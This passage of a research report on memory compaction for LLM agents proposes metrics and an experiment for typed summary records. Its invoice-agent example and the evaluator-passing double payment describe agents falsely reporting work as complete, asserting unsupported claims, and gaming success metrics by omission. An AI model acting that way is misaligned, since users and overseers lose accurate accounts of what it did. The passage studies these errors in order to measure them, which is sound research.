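| With the reward for summaries | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| With the correction of later actions | 60.3% | 47.1% |
| With both | 62.8% | 51.1% |

The reward for summaries did little by itself, and combining the two signals worked best. The model had only 4 billion parameters, and the 4.6-point gain on BrowseComp-Plus is about seven questions out of 150.

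This signal could detect some status errors without any labels. If a summary wrongly records a reminder as sent, the agent skips the email it would have sent with its full history, and the distortion rises. But the signal catches the error only if the agent reaches that decision before the next compaction. The method also uses the full-history agent as its standard, so it doesn't penalize a summary for a mistake that agent would have made too.

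### Whether better models still need types

Stronger models seem to write better summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules than GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex also got worse from about the eighth compaction, while GPT-5.4 showed no decline after 16 or more. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* suggests that newer models may be better at this, or that training with million-token windows may have given them more practice, but its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

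But better models still repeat actions. With the working memory that Sourati and colleagues tested, the share of GPT-6 Astra's runs with at least one repeated action rose by 12 percentage points, one of the largest increases among the seven models. Some errors also don't depend on how well a model reasons. In Li's experiment, even the strongest models often duplicated requests that took effect late.

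Labels on inferences and plans may therefore matter less as models improve, since a model that summarises well can write "probably" or "not yet" where needed. Effect records will probably remain useful, because the program has information about each request that the model may never receive.

### Errors that a task score misses

Most of these results are success rates, and an agent can succeed at a task while making exactly the errors that typed records should prevent. The run that paid Alex twice passed every requirement of its evaluator. Three rates would count such errors directly:

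| Rate | Count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-effect rate | Intended effects that took place more than once | Intended effects that took place at least once |
| False-completion rate | Items the agent reported as complete that fail their completion test | All items the agent reported as complete |
| Unsupported-claim rate | Claims presented as fact that no tool output, log entry or user message establishes | All claims presented as fact |

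An intended effect is the result of one user intention, in the sense used for idempotency keys. The first rate comes from the receiver's records. A judge has to trace each claim to its original source to measure the third. Plans and guesses don't count if the text presents them as such.

Suppose the invoice agent has to remind 12 clients. One email times out and never arrives, and another client gets two. The agent reports that all 12 reminders went out and adds that one client forgot the bill. An evaluator that only counted emails would find the expected 12 and pass the run. The duplicate-effect rate is 1 in 11, or 9%, because 11 clients got at least one email. The false-completion rate is 1 in 12, or 8%. Two of the report's 13 claims lack support (that the missing reminder went out and that a client forgot the bill), so the unsupported-claim rate is 15%.

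An agent could get a perfect score on the first two rates by sending nothing and reporting nothing, so researchers should publish them with the number of omissions and the ordinary success rate.

### An experiment that would isolate the labels

The gains described so far don't show how much type labels contribute. The summary checks that raised success by a few points also deleted or restored content. When Liao and colleagues removed the scores from their belief memory, they took away information as well as changing the format.

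A direct test would keep the content fixed:

1. Let an agent work until it issues an action with a side effect, then interrupt it. In some runs the effect has taken place, and in others it hasn't.
2. Save the state of the environment, so that every continuation starts from the same point.
3. Write several versions of the same summary, equal in length.
4. Continue many times from each version, and count duplicates, omissions and false completions from the receiver's records.

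The third step is harder than it looks, because an entry's type is itself information. A line about a reminder that timed out could take three forms:

| Version | Line in the summary |
|---|---|
| Neutral tag | "Record entry: reminder to Hartley, invoice 1042" |
| Type label | "Unknown outcome: reminder to Hartley, invoice 1042" |
| Ordinary prose | "The reminder to Hartley, invoice 1042, may have gone out" |

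Comparing the neutral tag with the type label would show whether the agent benefits from knowing the status. Comparing the label with a prose sentence that gives the same information would show whether the label works better, and only this comparison isolates the effect of typing. A version with some wrong labels would also be useful, because summarisers will sometimes mislabel entries. The unsupported-claim rate should come from the agent's final report, since the summaries contain the same claims by design.

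The experiment would need about 430 continuations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in duplicates from 10% to 5%, and more if many of them branch from the same session.

No published study seems to have changed only the type of a record while keeping its content the same, though one may exist. Some studies come close, but they change the content along with the type. *WorldLines* (2026) withheld either belief records or facts about the state of the world from an agent on 62 questions. *ECoMEM* (2026) removed the records of completed steps from a robot's memory but kept its camera images the same.

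The closest test of keeping plans apart from completed actions is in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026). Its assistant stores intentions and retires each one-off intention once it has issued the action. Without that rule, the assistant raised more false alarms with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence for moving a plan out of the active list as soon as the program sends the request. But a retired intention presumably no longer prompts the assistant at all, so the test doesn't show whether labelling the entry instead would have been enough.
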